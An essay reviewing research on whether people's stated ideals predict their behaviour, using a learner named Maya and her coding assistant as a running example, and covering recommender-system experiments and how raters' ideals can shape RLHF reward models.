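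George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had already found behaviour like this in a 1984 experiment. Students held an arm in very cold water, exercised, and then put the arm back in the water. The researchers told some students that people with healthy hearts can tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to change it. Changing how long they kept an arm in the water couldn't make their hearts healthier, but it could reassure them about their hearts. The experiment doesn't show that people who overstate their gym visits are doing the same thing, since they might simply believe what they say.

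### Honest mistakes about oneself

Some idealised statements are sincere predictions that turn out to be wrong. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students about an upcoming charity flower sale. Of the students, 83% predicted that they would buy at least one flower, and on average they expected 56% of their peers to do so. In fact, 43% bought one.

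The same thing happened when people chose how much of a $5 payment to give to charity. They predicted that they would give $2.44 on average and that others would give $1.83, but the actual average was $1.53. In both cases, people were too optimistic about everyone, but their predictions about others were much closer to the truth.

According to Epley and Dunning, part of the difference arises because people consider what most people do when predicting someone else's behaviour but tend to ignore it when predicting their own. Maya might know that most people who resolve to debug without help soon start asking for the answer, and still not expect to do so herself. If her first message was partly a prediction, this error could make it too hopeful even if she had no wish to flatter herself.

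### Does announcing an ideal weaken the effort to reach it?

If saying something makes people feel closer to the person they want to be, it might also reduce their need to act on it. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues tested this in *When Intentions Go Public* (2009) with German students who wanted to become psychologists or lawyers. They predicted that students would act less on an intention if another person had noticed it.

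In the first study, 49 psychology students wrote down two plans for studying in the coming week. The experimenter either read the plans or said that the page was there by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose plans had gone unread reported acting on each plan on an average of 2.70 days, compared with 1.92 days for those whose plans had been read. In the second study, law students who intended to make the most of educational opportunities could spend about 45 minutes on practice cases. They worked for 45.7 minutes if nobody had noticed their intention and 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had.

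The third study found a similar difference in how long aspiring clinical psychologists watched a therapy video, but only among those strongly committed to the career. In the fourth, 24 law students marked how much they felt like jurists at that moment. Those who had just told a group about their career plans felt more like jurists than those who had kept their plans private. Gollwitzer and colleagues conclude that having an intention noticed gives people a premature sense of being who they want to be.

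The evidence is suggestive but weak. The studies were small, and the 11-minute difference among strongly committed students in the third study came from just 13 people. The difference among all the aspiring clinical psychologists in that study was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. No direct replication seems to have been published, and Glessmer (2025) looked at later research on the question in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it* and found no clear answer.

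Larger bodies of research on goals in general suggest the opposite. *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) reviewed 141 papers on randomised trials of goal setting and concluded that goals work best when people set them publicly and face to face. Another meta-analysis, *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment*, found that tracking progress helps more when people report the results or make them public.

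These findings don't rule out the effect that Gollwitzer and colleagues reported, because they cover all kinds of goals, while the 2009 paper is about goals that define who someone is. Public goals may also work by making people answerable for the result, and the 2009 paper doesn't mention telling students in advance that anyone would check whether they followed through. Announcing an ideal might therefore weaken effort when the announcement earns recognition and the person doesn't expect anyone to follow up. But the 2009 paper's four studies aren't enough reason to warn people against sharing their goals.

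### What changes in a private chat with an AI?

Maya can read her own first message even when no other person is watching. She may be expressing an identity she values, reassuring herself about it, or predicting her own behaviour too hopefully. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume her message describes her habits accurately just because she had nobody to impress. It also shouldn't conclude that she doesn't care about programming if her habits fall short, since the students who overstated their gym visits seemed to value exercise as much as those who really went.

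What the assistant learns about Maya also depends on the source. A settings page that asks about her goals is like the survey question, because it invites her to think about who she wants to be. Her everyday requests are more like the text messages, since she makes them to get something done. But her chat history includes the evenings when she asked for code and may leave out the bugs she fixed alone, so an assistant that relied only on her requests could underestimate how often she lives up to her ideal.

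The assistant's reply might also affect Maya. In Gollwitzer and colleagues' experiments, only humans took notice of the students' intentions, so the results don't show whether "what a great goal!" from a chatbot would give her the same premature satisfaction. It might if she sees the assistant as a kind of audience. An assistant that later asked her how the debugging was going would be closer to the monitoring that helped people in the meta-analysis.

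Brenner and DeLamater suggest a way to get more accurate answers, though they have not tested it. Researchers could ask people about their aspirations first, giving them a chance to express the identity before they are asked about their behaviour. An assistant could likewise ask Maya what kind of programmer she wants to be, and then what she did the last time her code broke.

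## Do stated ideals predict what people do, or what they are glad to have done?

An assistant could read Maya's first message as a forecast of how often she will work things out herself, or as advice about which evenings she will later be glad of. The message would be a poor forecast and still good advice if Maya asked for finished code on most evenings but felt better afterwards about the evenings when she settled for a hint.

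Psychologists have tested such forecasts for decades, and economists have run similar tests involving money. Much of the evidence about what people are glad to have done comes from news feeds and social media, so applying it to a coding assistant requires more care.

### Do people act on the values they report?

Stated ideals predict what people do, but only loosely. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* compares people's values with their own reports of everyday acts, such as housekeeping. Most correlations between a value and a single act were weak, as expected, because the researchers had not picked the acts to express particular values. When they added many acts together, the correlation averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 depending on the value. Attitudes predict behaviour about as well. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction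 of Behavior* combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour.

Totals are easier to predict than single acts because the accidents of particular days tend to cancel out. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between a value and one act, and $\rho$ the average correlation between one act and another. The correlation between the value and the total of $n$ similar acts is then

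$$r_n = \frac{r_1\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

If a value's correlation with a single act ($r_1$) is 0.15 and the correlation between acts ($\rho$) is 0.1, the value barely predicts one act, but its correlation with the total of 20 acts is 0.39. Maya's message should likewise be a better guide to what she does over the next month than to what she does tonight.

Some values also predict behaviour better than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz found strong links for tradition and stimulation, moderate ones for self-direction and hedonism, and only marginal ones for achievement and benevolence. They suggest that social norms may explain the difference. If everyone expects you to help a colleague, you will probably help whether or not you value benevolence. Working out a bug alone at home is closer to self-direction, and nobody enforces it, so Maya's values can have more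 influence on whether she does it.

*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (2022) reports that the link is also stronger among people who rate a value highly. This may not carry over to ideals that people type into a settings page, because people who wish they lived by a value, like the students who overstated their gym visits, may rate it as highly as people who do live by it. The published correlations average over both groups, so the correlation for wishes alone is presumably lower. The published correlations may also be too high for both groups, because most of these studies rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, which can be as idealised as their values. The correlations are smaller when other people report the behaviour.

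### What a correlation of 0.37 means for one user

Suppose that people learning to code spend an average of 5 hours a week debugging without help, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 hours. Maya rates independence one standard deviation higher than the average learner does. With a correlation $r$ of 0.37, the best guess for her is

$$5 + 0.37 \times 2 \approx 5.7 \text{ hours}.$$

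The standard deviation around that guess is $2\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 1.9 hours. If the hours follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that Maya spends between 2.1 and 9.4 hours a week debugging alone. Without her rating, the range would have been 1.1 to 8.9 hours. Her rating raises the guess by about 45 minutes but narrows the range only slightly.

Of 100 people who value independence more than the typical learner does, about 62 will also practise it more than the typical learner, and 38 will practise it less. If values didn't predict behaviour at all, the split would be 50-50. A company choosing default settings for millions of users could use that difference, but it would help an assistant very little in deciding what to do about one message from Maya.

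### From intending to doing

The second half of Maya's sentence, "make me work things out myself", is closer to an intention than to a value, and intentions predict behaviour better. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes an analysis of 422 studies in which intentions correlated at 0.53 on average with later behaviour. By the same arithmetic, 68 out of 100 people with stronger intentions than most would also do more than most. Other reviews give lower figures. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.41 for exercise, across 92 studies and 47,548 people. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* cites reviews in which intentions account for 18 to 23% of the variation in behaviour, equivalent to correlations of 0.42 to 0.48.

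Changing people's intentions changes their behaviour less than these correlations might suggest. Sheeran and Webb report a meta-analysis of experiments that strengthened people's intentions by a medium to large amount. Behaviour rose by only 0.36 standard deviations. A random person whose intention was strengthened would do more of the behaviour than a random person from the control group about 60% of the time.

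One likely reason is that many people in the correlational studies intend to keep doing what they already do. A regular runner who intends to run next week is easy to predict. Maya is trying to change what she does, so the experiments are probably a better guide to her behavior than the correlations.

*Beyond the cross‐section* contrasts the variance approach with a second one, which expresses the gap as the share of people who fail to follow through. Rhodes and de Bruijn founded this second approach with a meta-analysis of physical activity studies, which covered 3,899 people and put the gap at 46%. Most of the gap comes from people who mean to act and don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers", and few people act without having meant to.

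Stability over time is the best sign that someone will act on an intention. It predicts action better than how certain people say they are, and it made a difference even in a study that measured intentions and behaviour six years apart. People are also more likely to follow through when an intention is based on their own beliefs about the results rather than on social pressure, and specific goals lead to better performance than "do your best". Someone who wrote "give me hints only, until I've tried for 20 minutes" would therefore be more likely to follow through than someone who wrote "push me".

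Several of the obstacles that Sheeran and Webb describe can stop people from acting on sincere intentions. In one experiment, 8% of young, healthy people forgot to carry out an intended act after a five-second delay, and 24% did when the researchers divided their attention. People who set goals when they are calm also underestimate how hunger or arousal will affect them later. Habits can take over without any decision. If Maya has spent three weeks pasting error messages into a chat window, seeing another one may be enough to make her paste it in.

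An overly optimistic goal makes a poor forecast, but it can still be worth having. Sheeran and Webb cite Zhang and Fishbach (2010), who found that people put more effort into optimistic goals than into realistic ones, and performed better as a result. If Maya aims to solve every bug alone and solves a third of them, her message predicted her behavior poorly, but with a more modest aim she might have solved only a quarter.

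### What people say they would pay

Users can type an ideal without having to act on it, and economists have measured how people's answers change when no real money is at stake. They ask what people would pay, both hypothetically and with real money. A common way to find the most someone would really pay is to ask them for a price and compare it with one drawn at random. If the drawn price is no higher than theirs, they must buy at the drawn price. People do best by naming their true limit, because a higher price risks a purchase they will regret and a lower one risks missing a bargain.

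*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found that the prices people said they would pay were 21% higher on average when the question was hypothetical than when real money was at stake. This difference, which economists call hypothetical bias, was larger for specialty goods and for more valuable products, where people can name sums they could not afford.

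Many textbooks recommend estimating what people would pay for a product by having them choose between imaginary products instead of asking them directly. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that these indirect methods overstated what people would really pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Making Maya choose between craftsmanship and speed may therefore not make her answer more accurate if that choice is also imaginary.

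People tend to overstate what they would pay by more when the good is not sold in shops, such as a protected wetland. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* draws on 462 observations from 87 economic valuation studies and concludes that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. Estimates in other reviews range from a median of 1.35 to an average of about three, though a few very large overstatements can raise an average. An offer to pay for a wetland may reflect who someone wants to be more than an offer to pay for a mug does. But people also have less practice pricing wetlands, so vanity need not be the cause of the larger overstatement.

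The questioner can reduce the bias. Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* and found that effective techniques include warning people that hypothetical answers tend to run high, convincing them that their answers will have consequences, and asking afterwards how certain they are. An assistant could quite easily do the second by telling Maya that if she says yes, it really will withhold finished code next week.

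### Are people glad when they get what they ideally want?

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the other use of an ideal, as advice. They built one system to recommend news articles people wanted to read and another to recommend articles people wished they wanted to read.

Khambatta and colleagues began with a training study in which 898 people looked at social media posts about 52 articles. For each article, participants said how likely they were to read it now and how likely they were to save it for later. They also rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers set aside ten of the articles and trained models to predict a person's "actual" and "ideal" ratings for those ten from their read-now and save-for-later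 answers about the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave read-now and save-for-later answers for the 42 articles. The models then predicted which of the ten remaining articles each person would actually most want to read, and which they would ideally most want to read. Each person was randomly assigned to receive one of these two recommendations or a random article. Both kinds of recommendation did better than random articles on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions picked different articles. The figures are averages on a seven-point scale, except for the first row and the payment.

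| Outcome | Article matched to actual preference | Article matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

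People clicked less on the articles that matched their ideals and enjoyed them less, but said reading them had done them more good. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it, so the higher ratings can't come from a few keen readers. The reported benefits were also similar whether or not people had chosen the article.

Readers in this experiment gave up only a little of what they wanted to get a lot more of what they wished they wanted, though. In a check on the training data, the article picked for actual preference beat its rival by only 4 points out of 100 on how much people actually wanted it. The article picked for ideal preference won by 15 points on how much people ideally wanted it. The choice also took up only about two minutes of readers' time, while Maya's ideal can take up her evening.

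The ten articles were also unusual, because Khambatta and colleagues picked them for the large gap between people's actual and ideal preferences. Even with these articles, the two systems would have recommended the same one to half of the people in the training study. For much of what people read, the article that tempts them and the one they would ideally choose may be the same.

The system that served ideals was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Someone who thinks they should read about personal finance has a reason to say that it made them better off, whether or not it did. Khambatta and colleagues asked people about this right after the reading and didn't check whether anyone's finances improved. The extra 35 cents a month was also hypothetical. People usually overstate hypothetical payments,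 though that should affect both groups.

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) raises a more general doubt about hindsight through an invented argument between technology executives. One executive proposes minimising the regret users feel when they review their past activity. A colleague objects that people who regret one course might have regretted the alternative even more, and that people without regrets may not know what they missed. Random assignment partly answers this objection by comparing people who got one article with similar people who got the other, but it can't do the same for Maya's whole career, which she will live only once.

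### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Khambatta and colleagues built their own recommender, while *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined Twitter's, which millions of people were using. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. Participants read both sets in a mixed order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

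Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it picked were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so people were spending more time on a feed whose political tweets they said they wanted less.

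Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's 20 or so tweets by their own answers and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile towards political opponents than those in the algorithm's timeline. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

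This drawback matters for ideals because many people would say they want to hear from those they disagree with, yet might still answer "no" to each such tweet. Milli and colleagues asked only about individual tweets, so they can't tell how many participants were in this position. A stated preference about one item is a considered judgement, but it can be as far from the person's ideal as a click is.

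The result also complicates the idea that people are less biased when they reflect than when they react quickly. Milli and colleagues discuss research by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Political loyalty seems to work differently, perhaps because people endorse it on reflection.

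The re-sorted timeline drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the timeline contained much less abuse of opponents and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. This suggests that the drawback is fixable, but the fix relies on a value that the researchers added and the users did not ask for.

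### Why more use can mean less satisfaction

Even if ideals are unreliable, going by conduct alone can also be a mistake. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why this is so even for a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

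Their model divides a person into two decision-makers. System 1 reacts impulsively to whatever is in front of it, while system 2 looks ahead and has a limited appetite. The person scrolls through a series of posts, and viewing each one means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing. A post is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to system 2 until system 2 has had enough, and nothing after that. After each post, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. The post appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, in which case the person automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue.

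In the simplest case, where a post's pull has nothing to do with its worth, system 2 wants an average of $1/(1-q)$ posts. Once it has had enough, system 1 drags the person through another $p/(1-p)$. The expected length of a session, $L$, and its net value to system 2, $U$, are therefore

$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{p\,W}{1-p}.$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $\bar{v}=2$ and $W=1$, so that each wanted post adds 1 point and each unwanted post takes 1 away.

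| Version of the feed | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($q=0.8$, $p=0.5$) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting ($q=0.8$, $p=0.8$) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More worthwhile ($q=0.875$, $p=0.5$) | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More tempting still ($q=0.8$, $p=0.9$) | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The second and third versions both lengthen the session from six posts to nine. A company that measures only session length would count them as equal successes, although one leaves the user much worse off and the other much better off. In the last version, the user would scroll through 14 posts if they opened the app, so system 2, which foresees this, never opens it. Kleinberg and colleagues use the model to explain why heavy users sometimes quit all at once, after a long period when every measure of engagement was rising.

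Some experimental evidence suggests that people use these services more than they would choose to. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues cite a study that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being and, once free to return, used Facebook 22% less than before. Morewedge and colleagues also point to Netflix customers, who tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones.

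Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, so their model doesn't prove that the watch list is right. Someone who thinks that people are entitled to their cat videos can reject the assumption. They also stress that appealing to system 1 isn't always harmful. For example, a party host whose guests are eating salad should keep refilling the bowl. Much of the code that Maya asks for may also be harmless to provide, such as a configuration file that she would learn nothing from writing herself.

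A chat with an assistant also leaves less room for impulse than a feed does. The next video can start by itself, while Maya has to type a request, which gives system 2 a moment to override the impulse. So her requests should reveal more about what she wants than the same number of scrolled posts. But the problem in the table remains, because a company that sees her sending more requests can't tell whether the assistant is teaching her well or has made her dependent on it.

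### Feeds that follow what users declare

Some platforms already use both users' behavior and their survey answers to rank posts. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can keep users coming back for longer. Engagement still dominates, partly because a platform sees thousands of clicks for every survey answer.

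Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who moved posts with a lot of partisan hostility further down people's Twitter feeds. People kept liking and sharing posts as much as before. This is some reassurance that a better feed wouldn't drive users away, but the researchers chose which posts to move down without using each user's declared values.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, propose feeds in which a user would describe their goals in ordinary language and a language model would search the web for material that fits them. The model would keep a description of the user's preferences that the user could read and correct. The feeds would be designed to serve what Lazar and colleagues call considered preferences, the choices people would make with enough information, better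 options and sufficient self-control.

Their paper presents an argument rather than a trial, and some of the evidence they cite is discouraging. Only a small minority of users use the feed controls that platforms already offer. Describing a goal in a sentence is easier than searching through menus, so a language model may do better, but the people who write the sentence will still tend to be those who think about their habits most.

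Morewedge and colleagues reject replacing behavioural data with stated preferences, because people often know which of two things they like better without being able to say why. They recommend collecting both and looking for where they disagree. A feed built that way would gather more information about a user who asks for poetry but watches cat videos, perhaps by showing a poem now and then and asking the next day whether it was worth the time.

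## What does training on human preferences do with people's ideals?

A feed that follows what users declare at least serves those same users. But in preference-based training, annotators, or raters, choose between pairs of answers, and their choices mostly shape how the assistant treats other people.

Suppose the conversation ends with Maya asking for finished code. The assistant could give the direct answer, which is the code, or the improving answer, which is a hint and a question about what she has tried. Many raters would want the direct answer if the deadline were theirs, but some of them may feel that a good assistant should give the improving one. Raters who choose it for that reason add their ideal of a good assistant to the training data.

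### From choices to rewards

The gap between the scores, or rewards, that a reward model gives two answers should match how often people choose one over the other. Developers usually connect the two with the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers $A$ and $B$ have rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a rater chooses $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 0.5 gives 62%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

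To fit the rewards, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, developers typically minimise a quantity called cross-entropy loss. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the choices that raters really made. Take a single pair of answers, where $k$ out of $n$ raters choose $A$. If $d$ is $A$'s lead and $P(d)$ is the probability that the formula gives for that lead, the loss is

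$$\text{loss}(d) = -k\log P(d) - (n-k)\log\big(1-P(d)\big), \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad d=\log\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

The fitted lead therefore depends only on how the raters split. Real reward models are neural networks that also have to score answers no rater has seen, but they are trained with the same loss.

When developers train the assistant on these rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If the starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and $c$ is the weight of the penalty, the assistant that strikes the best balance gives each answer with a probability proportional to

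$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time. With a lead of 0.5 and a penalty weight of 0.1, training makes the favoured answer $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the other, so the assistant gives it 99% of the time. A modest majority of raters can therefore produce an assistant that almost always gives the answer the majority chose.

### How a shared ideal can reverse the reward

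Suppose that when raters use an assistant for their own work, they favour the direct answer over the improving one by 0.5 reward units, so 62% choose the direct answer. When they label, their wish to endorse the improving answer adds 1.0 unit to it. The improving answer then leads by 0.5 units, and 62% choose it.

Out of 10,000 raters, about 6,225 choose the improving answer and 3,775 the direct one. The fitted reward therefore favours the improving answer by $\log(6225/3775)$, or 0.5, while the reward that describes the raters' everyday choices favours the direct one. With the same penalty as before, the assistant would give hints 99% of the time to people who would mostly rather have the code.

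Nothing in the data shows that this happened, because other combinations produce the same split.

| Possible explanation | Everyday lead of the improving answer | Change while labelling | Share choosing the improving answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters endorse hints but don't want them for themselves | −0.5 | +1.0 | 62% |
| Raters want hints and say so | +0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| Raters love hints but think an assistant ought to do as it is told | +1.5 | −1.0 | 62% |

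The raters might also disagree with one another, with 62% always choosing hints and 38% never choosing them. The developer could detect that split by showing the same people similar pairs several times, but still wouldn't know which row of the table is true.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help either. Going from 100 raters to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the fitted lead from about 0.21 to 0.02, which only makes the developer more confident in a figure that still includes the extra 1.0. In this example, the reward changes sign once more than half of the raters feel the wish.

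*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about the working conditions of paid annotators. They work in managed production systems, which may affect what they notice, tolerate or reward. If many annotators shift in the same direction, the learned reward becomes biased, even if each annotator works independently. The paper presents this as a plausible and testable source of distortion. An ideal shared by many annotators would bias the reward in the same way.

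A more elaborate formula might seem to solve the problem. A statistical overview, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes models that give each rater $j$ a separate "rationality" parameter, $\beta_j$. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it multiplies the gap between the two rewards:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j (r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

This lets the model rely more on careful raters than on erratic ones. But a positive $\beta_j$ can only stretch or shrink the gap, not reverse it. Raters who all endorse the same ideal would look reliable. To separate the ideal from everyday preference, a developer would need choices people made outside the labelling task.

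The extra 1.0 also isn't obviously an error. RLHF assumes that raters choose rationally and in line with their long-term objectives, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). If the raters' long-term objective is to become better programmers, their choices while labelling fit that assumption better than what they do at midnight.

### Do people choose differently when they are training an AI?

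The size of the shift in this example is invented, but people do change their choices when they believe an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, neither gets anything, so turning down a low offer costs the second player money.

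In their first experiment, 213 people each chose whether to accept or reject 24 proposals for splitting $10 that offered them $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training. People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less), but the two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike.

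People may have rejected unfair offers to benefit themselves later, since an AI that had learned to be fair would offer them more next time. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told some people that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group. The result was similar when nobody in the study would face the AI, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work.

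Treiman, Ho and Kool reported five experiments of this kind in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) and found that the change lasted. They invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. If so, labelling might bring some raters' behaviour closer to their ideals, though nobody has shown this for raters of AI answers.

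These participants gave up money, so they did more than state an ideal, but they didn't give up much. In the 2023 experiments, people received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents at most. A rater who picks the improving answer gives up nothing, because someone else will have to work through the hint. That could make the shift larger in RLHF than in the game.

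The reason for the shift is less clear. The webcam picture may have made people feel watched, in which case some of the extra fairness was an effort to look good. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and the researchers hadn't asked them about their motives.

A later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), reports three experiments on how much people deliberate. An AI would learn how to respond to participants' proposals, so accepting a low offer would bring in money now and could teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that they were relying more on intuition than on calculation. But someone who thought carefully and cared more about fairness than about a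 few cents would also have rejected them.

People's ratings don't always reflect their ideals. In Chen and colleagues' study, people's stated priorities did little to predict which individual answers they rated highly. The fairness of an offer of $2 out of $10 is easy to judge, but a rater may not see at a glance which of two long answers is more honest or thorough. An ideal probably influences ratings most when the two answers obviously differ on it, such as when one gives a hint and the other a finished function.

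### What raters think they are judging

The question "Which answer is better?" invites a verdict, unlike the similar-sounding "Which answer would you use?" *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking for a verdict changes people's answers even when, logically, it shouldn't. The researchers wrote four simple rules, including an office dress code and a school meal policy, and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

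One group answered descriptive questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a meal as a violation if a person had reported any of three forbidden features. The other group saw the rule and answered a normative question, whether the meal broke it. For each rule, 20 people in each group judged each of 2,000 items.

The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. The descriptive group was usually harsher. Telling that group what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", did not remove the difference.

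AI models trained on the descriptive labels also found more violations than people did in their direct verdicts. Training on these labels reduced accuracy about as much as throwing away 50 to 95% of the training data. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict might harm someone.

This experiment compares facts with verdicts, while Maya's case involves wants and ideals. Still, people were more lenient when they had to pass judgement, so a developer can't assume that asking raters what is "better" will always draw out the sterner ideal. Some raters might decide that withholding code from a person with a deadline is unkind.

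Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately tried to influence raters. Their participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for coins and for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short drives. Although everyone had learned the same scoring rules, there was more than one sensible way to compare two drives. A rater could add up the points each vehicle earned during the drive, known as the partial return, or judge how far its moves fell short of the best available ones, known as the regret. A vehicle that collects a coin while heading away from the goal can do well on partial return and badly on regret.

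When the researchers displayed one of these figures beside each drive, participants' choices followed it more closely, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the figures also worked, but when participants moved to a new game, only those who had learned partial return still applied it. The researchers suspect that learning both regret and a second game had tired the others out. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

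Maya's two answers resemble the two drives. Finished code scores well if the rater considers what she gets tonight, and a hint may score better if the rater considers the position she is in afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied a simple game rather than chatbot answers, and they intend their methods to improve the data by making people's choices match what the algorithm assumes. But a company could use similar methods to decide which of Maya's interests raters consider, for example by showing "time saved" or "what the user will learn" beside each answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a technical book, calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and says researchers have not thoroughly studied the effects of subtle changes.

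The book also shows two settings in which companies collect comparisons. In one, a labeller talks to a model through a tool built for gathering data. In the other, a ChatGPT user receives two answers side by side during an ordinary chat. The user has a task to finish, so that choice should be closer to an everyday preference. A developer with both kinds of data for similar requests could compare them. In the example above, the improving answer trails by 0.5 in ordinary use and leads by 0.5 in labelling, so the difference would recover the 1.0. The measured difference might be too small, because a user who sees two answers side by side may guess that the choice will train an AI.

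### Would consistency checks catch an ideal?

Developers could also try to clean the ratings before training on them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting responses into four categories: genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes, and measurement artifacts. Developers would train on genuine preferences, interpret constructed preferences with caution, and exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. They would address measurement artifacts, which reflect a fault in the task or a careless reading of it, by improving the task or the screening.

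To find out how often ratings are unstable, they looked for people who had scored very similar items more than once. The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's scores for AI answers. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, 136 (20%) received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the prompt and answer were identical.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

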